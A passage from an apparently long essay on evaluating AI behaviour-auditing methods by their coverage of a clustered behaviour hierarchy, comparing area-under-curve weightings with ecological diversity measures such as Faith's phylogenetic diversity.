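Allowing for the number of species also changed which places ranked as most diverse. The three regions in and around Australia with the highest raw totals for mammals were all in New Guinea. When Nipperess and Matsen instead calculated the diversity expected from 25 species in each region, two of the top three were in temperate Australia. Similarly, a method with many findings will usually have a higher curve than one with few, and comparing each curve with its method's own baseline shows whether the findings are unusually spread out for their number.

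The random baseline has to be computed from the same tree as the curve. If the first split of a 16-leaf tree separates one leaf from the other 15, half of all random sets of eight findings cover only the larger cluster, so coverage at k = 2 is 50% half the time and averages 75%. In the balanced tree, a random set gives 50% coverage at k = 2 only about once in 6,435 attempts.

Expected weighted coverage weights each cluster's chance of being found by its share of the census, and this average can be misleading. In the earlier census of 1,000 conversations, 850 belong to behaviour 1. Eight random findings have an expected weighted coverage of 50% at the leaves, but any given set of eight scores 92% if it includes behaviour 1 and 8% if it doesn't. It is therefore better to plot the range of random curves than the average alone.

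This baseline also assumes that every leaf is equally easy to find. An auditor who reads conversations at random will mostly see common behaviours. In the same census, eight random conversations would contain only about two different behaviours on average. An evaluator who wants to know whether a method does better than reading at random should sample conversations instead of leaves.

A curve below the baseline isn't necessarily a fault. Someone whose job is to investigate flattery should produce findings concentrated in the flattery branch.

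### Bugs in reinforcement-learning agents at three cuts

*Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives real counts at several cuts for another kind of AI system, reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to control something such as a cart or a simulated robot. The study's tool, DELTA, trains a second agent on records of the first one's behaviour, runs both from the same starting position, and reports a bug whenever the second agent earns a higher score.

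He and colleagues compared DELTA with three existing testing tools. In CartPole, where the agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart, the results show a trade-off between breadth and depth. The researchers divided the range of each of the four starting variables into five intervals and counted the resulting cells that contained at least one bug. DELTA found bugs in 81.0 cells on average, and GMT, one of the existing tools, found them in 43.6. However, the average distance between two bugs was larger for GMT (0.084 against 0.071). He and colleagues conclude that GMT's few bugs are probably far apart and unrelated, while DELTA finds a dense group of them.

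The number of cells covered is a count of covered clusters at a single cut. Four variables with five intervals each make 625 cells, so DELTA covered about 13% of them and GMT about 7%, although nobody knows how many cells contain a bug. The average distance measures spread directly, but it doesn't show where the gaps are. Two tight groups of bugs at opposite ends of the range would have a large average distance even if no bugs were found between them.

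The number of starting positions is also a poor measure of how many different things the agent does wrong, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore grouped the agent's runs from the bug-triggering positions by agglomerative clustering, measuring the difference between runs with dynamic time warping, which can compare sequences of different lengths. They cut each clustering tree at 10%, 20% and 30% of the distance at which its last two clusters merged, and called each resulting cluster a behavioural pattern. The figures below are averages over five runs.

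| Task | Bugs | Patterns at 0.10 | Patterns at 0.20 | Patterns at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 105.6 | 100.2 | 25.4 | 3.8 |
| MountainCar | 3,752.0 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Acrobot | 5,450.0 | 279.0 | 130.6 | 54.8 |
| Hopper | 1,738.8 | 1,029.8 | 93.8 | 56.6 |
| Walker2D | 1,543.2 | 1,505.6 | 1,111.2 | 445.2 |

MountainCar, in which a weak car has to climb a hill, has about 35 times as many bugs as CartPole. But its thousands of bugs fall into about four patterns even at the finest of the three cuts, where nearly every CartPole bug is its own pattern. At the coarsest cut, CartPole also has only about four patterns.

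Whether Hopper (a one-legged robot) or Acrobot (a two-part pendulum) has more patterns depends on the cut. Hopper has more than three times as many as Acrobot at 0.10, clearly fewer at 0.20, and about the same number at 0.30. Most of Hopper's patterns at 0.10 seem to be small variations on about a hundred broader ones. Acrobot's patterns merge more gradually, with the count roughly halving at each step.

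These figures are not coverage fractions, because they have no denominator. He and colleagues clustered the runs that DELTA had flagged and did not survey the agents' behaviour more widely. The cuts are also hard to compare between tasks, since each is a fraction of the largest distance in that task. One very unusual run in Hopper could increase that distance and make all three cuts coarser. This scaling could partly explain the change of order between Hopper and Acrobot.

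A researcher could turn the counts into coverage curves by pooling the bugs that the four tools found in one task, building a single tree from them, and counting how many clusters each tool reached at each cut. The curves would share a denominator, but that denominator would still leave out any bug that all four tools missed.

### Could one well-chosen level be enough?

The simplest alternative to a curve is to find the right level of the hierarchy and report the coverage there. Readers would get one number and wouldn't have to interpret the curve's shape.

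Analysts often choose the level with a statistical rule. In the elbow method, they plot the sum of squared distances between each item and the centre of its cluster against the number of clusters, k. The sum falls as k rises, and they look for the bend after which extra clusters reduce it much less. The silhouette method compares an item's average distance to the other items in its own cluster, a, with its average distance to the items in the nearest other cluster, b. Each item scores (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, so a score near 1 means the item fits its cluster well. Analysts pick the k with the highest average score.

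*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) is typical of current practice. To pick representative dialogues for a benchmark, it tests values of k from 10 to 50 in steps of five, then uses the silhouette score and the clustering error to choose 45 clusters for users' first queries and 20 for their second.

But the rules often disagree. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, ran many of them on artificial data with 25 groups. Different ways of finding the elbow gave answers from 3 to 38. The silhouette gave 21, because it left touching groups joined. The elbow method has no sound way to measure the bend, since the bend can move when the analyst rescales an axis or tries a wider range of k.

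A dataset can have more than one reasonable number of clusters. Schubert points out that both 8 and 25 are useful for this dataset. Going from 7 clusters to 8 improves the overall structure most, while 25 gives the finest division that the data support.

Data from language models may not have a natural level. *JE-IRT* (2025) groups the questions of a benchmark covering 57 academic subjects into k clusters, trying values of k from 37 to 87. The results were stable across random starting points, but the silhouette score was low for every k, so the questions don't fall into sharply separated groups.

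Researchers also disagree about the number of clusters in models' own output. An earlier study reported that different models' metaphors about time fall into two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) applies several clustering methods to 12 topics, and every method selects more than two clusters. When a language model labelled the images in 750 metaphors about time, one image was dominant and many others were less common.

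### Choosing clusters at different depths

A better version of the idea lets clusters come from different levels. Boucherie, Ahn and Lehmann (2026), in *Adaptive cut reveals multiscale complexity in networks*, point out that a horizontal cut through an unbalanced tree can lump distinct groups together in one branch while splitting another branch into fragments. Their method starts from the best horizontal cut. It then repeatedly tries merging a cluster with its neighbour in the tree or splitting one, and tends to keep the changes that improve a chosen quality measure.

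This adaptive cut beat the best single cut on 195 of 202 real networks, with an average improvement of 34%. The gains were largest for very unbalanced trees. On an artificial network whose groups were all equally dense, the adaptive cut made almost no difference (0.622 against 0.620), but when density varied between groups, it raised the score from 0.325 to 0.45. The method is designed to maximise this same score, so the 34% improvement doesn't show that the clusters are more useful. But on the artificial network with varying density, Boucherie and colleagues also found that the adaptive clusters matched the true groups better.

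A table in *Breaking the hierarchy* gives results for LInCS, another method of this kind. The best single level has 167 clusters with at least two members, and the next has 82. LInCS finds 219 by picking clusters from different levels.

*FOSC-X* (Simpson and Campello, 2026) searches the whole tree for the best set of separate clusters. The algorithm works up from the leaves, compares each cluster with the best selection from the parts below it, and keeps whichever scores higher. It can also return the next-best selections in order, and it accepts limits on the number of clusters.

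Simpson and Campello's examples show why one best answer may not be enough. In a dataset with five true groups, the highest-scoring selection has three clusters, and the second-best has all five. The three-cluster selection also has the better silhouette score. In another dataset, the algorithm returns 17 clusters without limits, 3 if the user allows at most 10, and 9 if the user also requires at least 4. They argue that several clusterings of the same data can be valid, depending on the level of detail and the intended use.

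These methods expose a weakness of the coverage curve. Every point on the curve comes from a horizontal cut, so in an unbalanced tree each point may mix clusters that are too broad with others that are too narrow. An evaluator with a good adaptive selection can report its coverage as a separate point beside the curve.

### When the decision fixes the level

Perhaps the level should depend on how people use the clusters. *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026) tests four similarity thresholds for merging clusters of texts. The quality scores improve up to the strictest threshold, 0.90, but that setting produces many small, redundant clusters that are hard to interpret and summarise, so the paper uses 0.85.

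Suppose a developer has one team for each of four broad kinds of misbehaviour, and a team can start work as soon as it has one example. The developer needs the coverage at k = 4. Method C finds an example for every team, while method B finds none for two of them. If each individual behaviour needs its own repair, the developer needs the recall at the leaves, where the two methods tie.

This argument is convincing when the decision is known in advance and is the same for every reader. The evaluator should choose the level before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick the one that makes their method look best. Reporting recall alongside coverage at that level also helps. A method with two findings, in different quarters, has the same 50% coverage at k = 4 as method B, but its recall is 12.5% instead of 50%. For a single decision at a known level, these two numbers are probably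 enough.

The curve is more useful than a single fraction when readers face different decisions, as they do when an auditor publishes a general report on a model. A regulator might care about ten broad risks, and an engineer about hundreds of specific faults. The curve also helps when the chosen level is somewhat arbitrary, because readers can check whether neighbouring levels give much the same result. It also helps the auditor decide whether to search new branches or look more closely at the ones already covered.

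Hurlbert similarly advised ecologists to plot the whole curve of the expected number of species against sample size. A comparison at one sample size permits only limited conclusions, because the collection with more species in a small sample may have fewer in a large one.

### The list of missed clusters

The coverage curve doesn't show which clusters a method has missed. If a fourth method found behaviours 1 to 8, its curve would be identical to method B's, even though the two methods share no findings. This difference matters a great deal if behaviours 1 to 8 are ways of deceiving users and 9 to 16 are odd formatting habits. The curves also don't show that the two methods together would find every behaviour.

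An evaluator should therefore publish a list of the missed clusters with every curve. To keep the list short, each gap should be given at the highest level where the method found nothing. Method B's list has one entry, the cluster of behaviours 1 to 8. Method C's list has eight, all single behaviours. Method A's list has seven: the quarter from 13 to 16, the pairs 3–4, 7–8 and 9–10, and the single behaviours 2, 5 and 12.

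Each entry should have a name, the number of leaves in the cluster, its share of the conversations, and a judgement of how serious the behaviours are. It should also record whether the auditor searched that part of the tree. If they searched and found nothing, the method failed to detect behaviours recorded in the census. If nobody searched, the gap may only reflect a lack of time.

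## What does the area under the curve measure?

The coverage curve has a value for every cut, which is inconvenient for a reader who wants to rank several methods. The area under the curve reduces it to one number. Dividing an area by the width of the axis gives an average height, so we can always write the result as

area = sum over the cuts of w(k) × c(k)

where the weights w(k) add up to 1. Each weight is the share of the horizontal axis that the cut occupies. Whoever chooses the axis therefore chooses how much each level of the hierarchy counts.

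### Four possible axes

The simplest axis is the level number, which weights every level equally. But a level may not mean the same thing throughout the tree. *Exploring the Concept of Lineage Diversity across North American Forests* (2019) gives the example of the pine genus, which may be 100 million years old and so older than most families of flowering plants, although a genus is supposed to be narrower than a family. The average also changes if the clustering software inserts an extra level.

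A second choice for the horizontal axis is the number of clusters, k. The finest cuts then take up most of the axis. In the values hierarchy of Huang and colleagues, which has levels of 5, 26, 266 and 3,307, the stretch between the last two levels takes up 92% of the axis. The area therefore depends very little on how a method did at the top of the hierarchy.

On a logarithmic axis, every doubling of k has the same width, and the three stretches in the values hierarchy take up 25%, 36% and 39% of the axis. Tamkin and colleagues set a constant ratio between the sizes of Clio's levels, so those levels are about equally spaced in log k, and a logarithmic axis gives almost the same weights as an axis of level numbers.

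The fourth axis is the dissimilarity at which clusters merge, or height in a dendrogram. The weight of a cut into k clusters is the range of heights over which a horizontal line crosses exactly k branches. If four tightly packed clusters are far apart, the cut at k = 4 gets a large weight. With this axis, the weights come from the data, provided that the distances are meaningful.

### The ranking of methods A and B can reverse

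The choice matters even in the 16-leaf tree. Excluding the root, method A's coverage at the four cuts is 1, 0.75, 0.375 and 0.1875, and method B's is 0.5 at every cut. The plain average is 0.578 for A and 0.5 for B, so A ranks higher.

Now suppose each cut's weight is proportional to its number of clusters. There are 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 clusters below the root. Method A covers 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 11 of them and method B covers 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15. The areas are 11/30 (0.367) and 15/30 (0.5), so B ranks first.

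| Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for each level | 0.578 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| From the k axis, with straight lines between the points | 0.446 | 0.5 | 0.857 |
| Proportional to the number of clusters | 0.367 | 0.5 | 0.733 |

Method A leads B by 0.5 and 0.25 at the two coarser cuts and trails by 0.125 and 0.3125 at the two finer ones, so which of them ranks higher depends on how much weight the coarser cuts get. Method C's curve is never below either of the others, so it stays in first place whatever the weights.

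Reporting coverage at a single level is the special case in which one cut has all the weight. Using the area therefore replaces the problem of choosing a level with the problem of choosing weights. This choice is easier to overlook because a reader who sees "area = 0.58" can't tell that anyone made it. As with a single level, an evaluator should fix the axis, which sets the weights, before seeing the results and state it beside the number.

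At a cut with k clusters and weight w(k), each covered cluster adds w(k)/k to the area. Under the plain average, covering one of the two halves of the 16-leaf tree adds 1/8, while covering a single leaf adds 1/64. If the weights are proportional to the number of clusters, every covered cluster adds 1/30, whatever its size.

### Why the root should be left out

Every method scores 1 at the root, so including the root raises all the averages and brings them closer together. In the 16-leaf tree, the plain averages become 0.663 for A and 0.6 for B.

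The effect is worse for a method that has found very little. One finding in the values hierarchy gives a plain average of about 0.06 over the four levels. Adding the root as a fifth level raises the average to 0.25. A reader could easily take this for a respectable score, although the method has found only one of 3,307 values.

Including the root would make the area arbitrary on the dissimilarity axis. A line at any height above the last merge crosses exactly one branch, so the evaluator could bring every method's average as close to 1 as they wanted by extending the axis upwards. The axis should therefore stop where the last two clusters merge.

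### The distance to the nearest finding

The area under the weighted curve has a simple meaning when the axis is dissimilarity. For any conversation in the census, d is the height at which its branch first joins a branch that leads to a finding. If the conversation belongs to a behaviour that the method has found, d is 0.

A cut at height h places the conversation in a covered cluster exactly when h is at least d. Weighted coverage at h is therefore the share of conversations whose d is no greater than h. Averaging over all heights from 0 to the height of the root, T, gives

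area = 1 − (average of d) / T

The area measures how close a typical conversation is to the nearest finding, on a scale where 1 means the method has found every behaviour.

We can check this with method A. Suppose pairs merge at height 1, quarters at 2, halves at 3 and the whole tree at 4, and all behaviours are equally common. Three behaviours are findings and have d = 0, another three have d = 1, six have d = 2, and the four in the missed quarter have d = 3. The average d is 27/16, or 1.69, and 1 − 1.69/4 is 0.578, the same as the plain average of the curve. For method B, half the behaviours have d = 0 and the rest have d = 4, which gives 0.5.

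This meaning belongs to weighted coverage, which need not equal the coverage fraction in a less balanced tree.

### Faith's phylogenetic diversity

Ecologists have worked with a closely related quantity, phylogenetic diversity, for more than thirty years. Daniel Faith introduced it in *Conservation evaluation and phylogenetic diversity* (1992) to help conservationists who could not protect every species choose which ones to protect, so as to keep as many different biological features as possible. Nobody can list all the features of every species, so Faith used the evolutionary tree to predict them. Phylogenetic diversity is the total length of the branches connecting a set of species to the root of that tree.

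Faith (2007), in *The Role of the Phylogenetic Diversity Measure, PD, in Bio-informatics*, describes the original example, a tree of bumble bees. In one set of nine species, the first adds 11 units of branch length, the second adds 10 because it shares a unit with the first, and the third adds 8. All nine total 66 units. A second set has ten species but totals only 50 units, because more of them are close relatives.

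Faith wrote the 2007 paper to settle a dispute about whether the path to the root counts. Some authors had included only the branches that connect the species to one another. Coverage has to include the path, because otherwise a method with a single finding would score nothing, and method B would get no credit for the branch that joins its half of the tree to the root. Faith also notes that a more distant root would turn 66 into 100 + 66 or 10,000 + 66. This wouldn't affect the difference between two sets' totals, but it would make their ratio almost 1. Including the root in the coverage curve causes the same problem.

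Phylogenetic diversity is related to the curve through m, the number of covered clusters at each height. If we slice the tree horizontally at a given height, m is the number of branches we cut that lead down to at least one finding. Such a branch of length L is cut over a range of heights of length L, so it adds L to the integral of m over height. The integral is therefore the total length of all branches above the findings, which is Faith's measure.

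Chao, Chiu and Jost (2010), in *Phylogenetic diversity measures based on Hill numbers*, write this as a formula. They divide the tree's height T into segments of length T₁, T₂ and so on, within which the number of branches (S₁, S₂ and so on) stays the same. The average number of branches is

(T₁/T) × S₁ + (T₂/T) × S₂ + … = PD / T

where PD is phylogenetic diversity. Their figure shows a tree with four species. A slice near the tips cuts four branches. Further up, species 2 and 3 have merged and a slice cuts three. Near the root, species 1 has joined them and a slice cuts two.

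Suppose the three segments are 5, 3 and 2 units long. The whole tree then has a length of 5 × 4 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 33. If a method has found species 1 and 4, two branches in every segment lead to a found species, so the found length is 2 × 10 = 20, or 61% of the total. If it has found species 2 and 3 instead, the found length is 5 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 15, or 45%. Recall is 50% in both cases.

The found share of the total length is also a weighted average of the coverage curve. If T(k) is the range of heights with k clusters, then

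found share = sum of T(k) × m(k) / sum of T(k) × k

and since m(k) = k × c(k), each cut's weight is proportional to T(k) × k. For species 1 and 4, the coverage fractions are 2/4, 2/3 and 2/2, and the weights are 20/33, 9/33 and 4/33, which gives 20/33 again.

When the levels are equally far apart, T(k) cancels and only the number of clusters remains. This is how the 16-leaf tree gives 11/30 for method A and 15/30 for B. Chao and colleagues describe the same case for ordinary classifications of species. If every level, such as genus or family, has a length of one unit, the total length is the number of groups in the tree.

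Two reasonable measures, the plain area under the curve and Faith's measure, rank A and B differently on the same tree with the same heights. The area averages the fraction covered over all heights, while Faith's measure adds up branch lengths, and most branches are near the leaves.

Frequency can also change a ranking. Chao and colleagues extend the formula to account for how common each species is, and apply it to two plots of a forest in Michigan, one of which foresters had thinned. The thinned plot had more lineages on average whatever depth of tree they used, but when common species counted for more, the unthinned plot was more diverse at almost every depth.

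### Old and recent branches

The forest study from 2019 criticises Faith's measure for giving too little weight to the deeper parts of the tree. The number of lineages in a tree of living species can only rise towards the present, and it rises exponentially if species split at a constant rate, so most of the area comes from recent times. In one made-up example, two groups of trees have the same phylogenetic diversity, although the first had four times as many lineages as the second 70 million years ago and the second had four times as many as the first 5 million years ago.

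The study proposes *time-integrated lineage diversity*, or TILD, which takes the logarithm of the number of lineages, n(t), before integrating:

TILD = integral of log n(t) over time, from the root to the present

Doubling from 2 lineages to 4 then adds as much as doubling from 20 to 40. This is meant to give old and recent lineages equal weight.

The researchers tested this on records from 177,549 forest plots across the contiguous United States. They pooled the plots into grid cells and repeatedly drew 50 trees at random from each cell that had enough, to make the cells comparable. They then compared each measure's ranking of the cells with the ranking by number of lineages at every depth of the evolutionary tree, back to 350 million years ago. The average rank correlation was 0.76 for TILD and 0.67 for phylogenetic diversity.

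The change of measure altered the standing of several regions:

- The southeast Coastal Plain, the southern Rocky Mountains and the Pacific Northwest did better under TILD. The wetter western forests, which include many old conifer lineages, drew level with those in the east.
- The southern Appalachians and the Midwest did better under phylogenetic diversity.
- The Northern Plains ranked above the Southern Plains under phylogenetic diversity and below them under TILD. Most Northern Plains cells had only one lineage until about 120 million years ago, when the main group of flowering plants began to diversify.

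TILD's higher average correlation supports using it to summarise the whole tree, but it followed the number of lineages more closely in the distant past than in recent times, whereas phylogenetic diversity did the opposite. The study recommends reporting both measures.

An evaluator could also take the logarithm of the number of covered clusters, m. For the 16-leaf tree, summing log₂ m over the four cuts and dividing by the maximum gives 0.575 for method A and 0.6 for B, so B is still ahead, but by much less than under Faith's measure. Dividing by k at each cut, as the coverage fraction does, is a stronger correction and puts A ahead. Both corrections are easy to confuse with a log k axis, which changes the spacing of the cuts but not their heights. The plain average of the coverage fraction over log k is probably the easiest of these options to explain, and the found share of clusters is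 a useful second figure because it favours B instead.

### Using the area to decide what to look for next

An auditor who wants to raise the area could use a greedy algorithm, which picks whichever behaviour adds the most at each step. Greedy algorithms often give poor results because a choice that looks best early on can rule out a better combination later. For phylogenetic diversity, however, the greedy choice is always optimal, as Mike Steel proved in *Phylogenetic diversity and the greedy algorithm* (2005).

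Steel (2005) gives the property behind the proof in the lecture slides *Phylogenetic diversity*. If a set of species Y is larger than another set X, we can always move at least one species found only in Y to X without lowering the sum of the two sets' diversities.

Suppose X is the best set of its size and Y has one more species. After the move, Y is the same size as X was, so its diversity can't exceed what X had. The enlarged X must therefore be at least as diverse as Y was before the move. Since Y could be any set of that size, adding the best single species to X gives the best set of the next size.

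Steel credits Nee and May (1997) with the result for trees in which all the leaves are equally far from the root, as in a dendrogram. Whatever weights the evaluator chooses, each covered cluster adds a fixed amount to the area, which we can treat as the length of a branch. The more general result therefore implies that, under the one-finding rule, the greedy algorithm maximises every version of the area.

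In the 16-leaf tree, method A has reached every quarter except the one from 13 to 16. Any behaviour in that quarter would cover a new quarter, a new pair and a new leaf, raising the plain average by 7/64, or about 0.11. Behaviour 2 would cover only a new leaf and add 1/64, so the auditor should look in the missed quarter first.

Pardi and Goldman (2005), in *Species Choice for Comparative Genomics*, prove that the greedy algorithm also makes the best possible additions to a badly chosen starting set. They were studying which animals' genomes to sequence. If several laboratories can each sequence one more mammal, each can choose the species that adds the most to those already sequenced or announced. The laboratories need to tell one another their choices, but they don't need a joint plan. With the tree that Pardi and Goldman used, the next five choices would be the tenrec, the hedgehog, the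 rock hyrax, the tree shrew and the dog-faced fruit bat. Several audit teams could divide up a behaviour hierarchy in the same way.

Pardi and Goldman also allow for preferences. Biologists sequenced the rat soon after the mouse, which added little diversity but made sense because both are important in medical research. To account for such preferences, Pardi and Goldman lengthen the branch that ends in each species by an amount that reflects its importance. An auditor could lengthen the branches of dangerous behaviours in the same way, and the greedy algorithm would still find the best compromise between diversity and importance. *Phylogenetic diversity within seconds* (2006) gives a version that is fast even for large trees, since its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of leaves.

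Behaviours differ from species in that a laboratory can order a tenrec, but an auditor has to search for a behaviour and may not find it. It makes sense to use the tree as a guide when auditing a model. But because the tree reveals what the census contains, people testing whether a method can discover behaviours unaided should not see the tree until they have submitted their findings.

### Does a larger area mean more of what matters?

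Conservationists value branch length mainly because they expect more of it to mean a greater variety of biological traits. Mazel, Pennell and colleagues (2018), in *Prioritizing phylogenetic diversity captures functional diversity unreliably*, tested this on more than 15,000 species of mammals, birds and tropical fish. For each family or region, they chose sets of species with the greatest phylogenetic diversity, measured the range of traits such as body size and diet in each set, and compared it with the range in random sets of the same size.

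The sets with the greatest phylogenetic diversity had 18% more trait diversity than random sets on average, but they had less in 36% of the individual comparisons. Mazel and colleagues suggest two reasons. Close relatives, such as the cheetah and a small desert cat, can be very different, and a set chosen for phylogenetic diversity usually includes only one of them. Distant relatives, such as some bats in New Guinea, can also have similar traits.

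Both problems could arise with behaviours. The descriptions of a harmless behaviour and a dangerous one may be close together in the tree. A method could also gain a lot of area by finding several odd, remote behaviours that nobody cares about. The area is a reasonable guide to where to search when the auditor knows nothing else, but an auditor who knows which behaviours are serious should use that knowledge directly.

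Bordewich, Rodrigo and Semple (2008), in *Selecting taxa to save or sequence*, raise the further objection that maximising phylogenetic diversity can lead to counterintuitive selections. They prefer sets in which even the two closest members are far apart, and give a greedy algorithm for finding them. They show that, in a dendrogram, the set this algorithm selects also has the greatest phylogenetic diversity, so the auditor can satisfy both criteria.

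### Scattered findings and a stricter rule

Anyone who knows how the area works can raise it with few findings by looking for just one behaviour in each broad cluster. In the 16-leaf tree, two findings, one in each half, give a plain average of 0.469, while Method B found eight behaviours and scored only 0.5.

In a larger tree, it is easier to get a high score from a few well-spread findings. In the values hierarchy, 26 findings, one in each second-level cluster, would cover the top two levels completely. The plain average over the four levels would be 0.53, even though the method had found fewer than 1% of the values. Weighting each level by its number of clusters lowers the score to 0.023, because the findings cover only 83 of the 3,604 clusters. But the score then depends almost entirely on the finest level, so the evaluator could simply report recall.

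A stricter rule for covering a cluster is a better answer. The table compares the plain average under the one-finding rule with the average under the rule that requires half of the leaves.

| Findings | One finding is enough | At least half of the leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Two, one in each half | 0.469 | 0.094 |
| Method A | 0.578 | 0.141 |
| Four, one in each quarter | 0.688 | 0.188 |
| Method B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
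| Method C | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Method A loses most of its score because its findings are few and scattered, while methods B and C keep all of theirs. This drop does not necessarily mean that method A was designed to inflate its score, since a broad first survey would produce the same pattern. Publishing the area under both rules would let readers see how much of a high score comes from clusters that the method has barely explored.

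Under stricter rules, a finding's value depends on what else the method has found, and the greedy algorithm can go wrong. Suppose a cluster counts only when the method has found every leaf in it, and an auditor wants to cover as many clusters as possible with four findings. Behaviours 1 to 4 cover seven clusters (four leaves, two pairs and a quarter). After the greedy algorithm finds 1 and 2, however, 3 and 5 are tied because each adds one leaf. If it picks 5, it will then pick 6 and finish with six clusters.

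### Can distances between texts serve as branch lengths?

The area over dissimilarity, the average distance to a finding and Faith's measure all need branch lengths. For behaviours, these would usually come from text embeddings. For example, *A bottom-up taxonomy of student discourse with a Socratic AI physics tutor* (2026) embedded 833 short labels and measured the cosine distance between every pair, which depends on the angle between their embeddings. It then applied agglomerative clustering, using the average distance between groups, and stopped once no two groups were closer than a chosen threshold. Continuing to the root would give a complete dendrogram with a height for every merge.

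The heights of the curve are only as reliable as the distances used to compute them. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared the cosines from six embedding models with people's ratings of how similar two sentences are, on a scale from 0 to 1. All six models ranked the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations to the human ratings between 0.81 and 0.86. But pairs with a cosine of about 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 under one model and 0.189 under another.

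The area under the curve can change substantially between two embedding models that merge clusters in the same order but at different heights. Suppose one model gives the 16-leaf tree merge heights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and another gives 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The clusters and coverage are the same at every cut. But when coverage is averaged over height, method A scores 0.73 with the first model and 0.38 with the second, while method B scores 0.5 with both, so the methods' ranking depends on the embedding model.

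Axes based on k or the level number avoid this problem because they use only the clusters at each cut. Rescaling the distances can still affect them when the algorithm works with averages, because it can change which groups merge first.

Tacheny's remedy is to calibrate each embedding model by fitting an increasing function that converts its cosine into the rating a person would give. This reduced one model's average error from 0.354 to below 0.02 on new pairs from the same benchmark. But the converted values did not match people's ratings on two other datasets, perhaps because those raters had judged whether sentences were related rather than similar. An evaluator would therefore need to collect ratings for pairs of behaviours in their own census.

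Calibration can't correct the order of the pairs, so the embedding model has to order them correctly. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested 19 models and found that cosine works well when a model's embeddings vary about equally in many directions. For the ten models like this, no other simple measure was meaningfully better. In the other nine, a few directions held much of the variation, and the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with human judgements by 0.055 on average. A quick check is the share of total variance in the most variable dimension. Parupudi treats a share above 1% as a warning.

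Merge heights seem good enough to serve as branch lengths if the embedding model passes this check, the evaluator has calibrated the model's distances against people's judgements of similar material, and a second model gives the same ranking of methods. Clio's hierarchies have no merge heights, because Claude chooses each cluster's parent. PRIMER-e, an ecological software company, explains in its online manual that measures based only on a tree's shape are appropriate when the branch lengths are entirely unknown. For a Clio tree, that means counting clusters or averaging over levels.

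Even accurate distances measure only one kind of difference. In *Facets of phylodiversity*, Kling, Mishler and colleagues (2018) gave the branches of one evolutionary tree three sets of lengths, based on how often lineages split, how much their characters changed and how long they survived. Each set produced a different geographical pattern of diversity. Embeddings of behaviour descriptions measure similarity in meaning. If an evaluator cares more about which behaviours share a cause inside the model, or which harm users in the same way, the branch lengths should come from data on those causes or harms.

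## What follows when two methods' curves cross?

In the 16-leaf tree, method A has a larger area than method B with some weights and a smaller area with others, while method C has the largest area with all of them. A short proof that holds for any tree explains why.

Take two methods, X and Y, and let d(k) be X's coverage minus Y's at the cut with k clusters. If both areas use the same weights, then

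X's area − Y's area = sum over the cuts of w(k) × d(k)

Suppose X's curve *dominates* Y's, meaning that it is at least as high at every cut and higher at some. Then no d(k) is negative, and no weight is negative, so the weighted sum isn't negative either. X's area is at least as large as Y's whatever the weights, and strictly larger if every cut has some weight.

If the curves cross, X leads at some cuts and Y at others, so which method has the larger area depends on the weights. An evaluator can give either method the larger area by putting enough of the weight on a cut where that method leads, even if every other cut keeps some weight.

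Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, prove the same result for any index that is a weighted average of several scores. Their example is the traditional Human Development Index, which gives equal weight to a country's health, education and standard of living. In the 2004 data, Australia was 0.006 ahead of Sweden and scored higher on all three, so no change of weights can reverse their order. Ireland was also 0.006 ahead of Canada, but Canada scored higher on health, so some weights put Canada first.

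If one method dominates another, changing the weights can't reverse their ranking, but changing the rule for covering a cluster can. Method C dominates method B if one finding is enough to cover a cluster, but B dominates C if a method has to find every leaf in the cluster. An evaluator who reports dominance should therefore state the rule and check whether the result holds under a stricter one.

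### When do curves cross?

Two curves must cross if one method reaches more clusters at a coarse cut and the other finds more leaves. Both methods have the same denominator at any cut, so the one that reaches more clusters has higher coverage there. At the finest cut, coverage is recall, so the method that finds more leaves has higher coverage. Method A reaches three of the four quarters and method B reaches only two, but B finds eight leaves and A finds only three. Their curves cross between k = 4 and k = 8.

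Curves can also cross when both methods have the same recall. Suppose method D finds behaviours 1, 2, 9 and 10, and method E finds behaviours 1, 3, 5 and 7.

| Method | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: two whole pairs, one in each half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| E: one behaviour from each pair in the first half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Curves will probably cross often when the methods are of similar quality. Foster and colleagues found that only 4 of the 45 pairs among the ten countries with the highest Human Development Index in 2004 kept the same order under all weights. Among all 177 countries, 69.7% of pairs kept their order, because many were far apart.

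Two close curves are also more likely to cross when there are many cuts. An agglomerative tree has a cut for every value of k, so the curves can cross at thousands of points. If the method that is otherwise behind leads by one cluster at a single cut, that is technically a crossing.

### A crossing in image retrieval

In *Positive-First Most Ambiguous*, Zaher, Buisson and Joly report a reversal of this kind. Their task is to find images of a rare category in a large unlabelled collection. The user starts with one image from the category and five from outside it. A simple classifier learns from these six and scores every other image from 0 to 1, with higher scores for images that seem to belong. In each round, the user labels ten images chosen by the system, and the classifier learns again. The team used the datasets' own labels in place of a real user and ran up to 25 rounds, or 250 labelled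 images.

They compared several strategies for choosing the ten images. "Most Ambiguous" picks the images with scores closest to 0.5, because their labels should teach the classifier most. "Most Positive" picks the images with the highest scores. The team's own strategy starts with images that score just above 0.5 and moves on to higher scores. It uses images below 0.5 only if it can't fill the ten places otherwise.

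The team wanted to measure variety as well as the number of images found. In their example, 30 pictures of birds on similar branches are less useful than 30 that show birds flying, hunting and nesting. They used k-means to sort each category's images into K clusters, and defined coverage as the share of clusters in which the user had found at least one image. They averaged the figures over ten runs of k-means to make them more stable.

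These are the results after 25 rounds on ImageNet-LT, a dataset with a few large categories and many small ones:

| Strategy | K = 16 | K = 32 | K = 64 |
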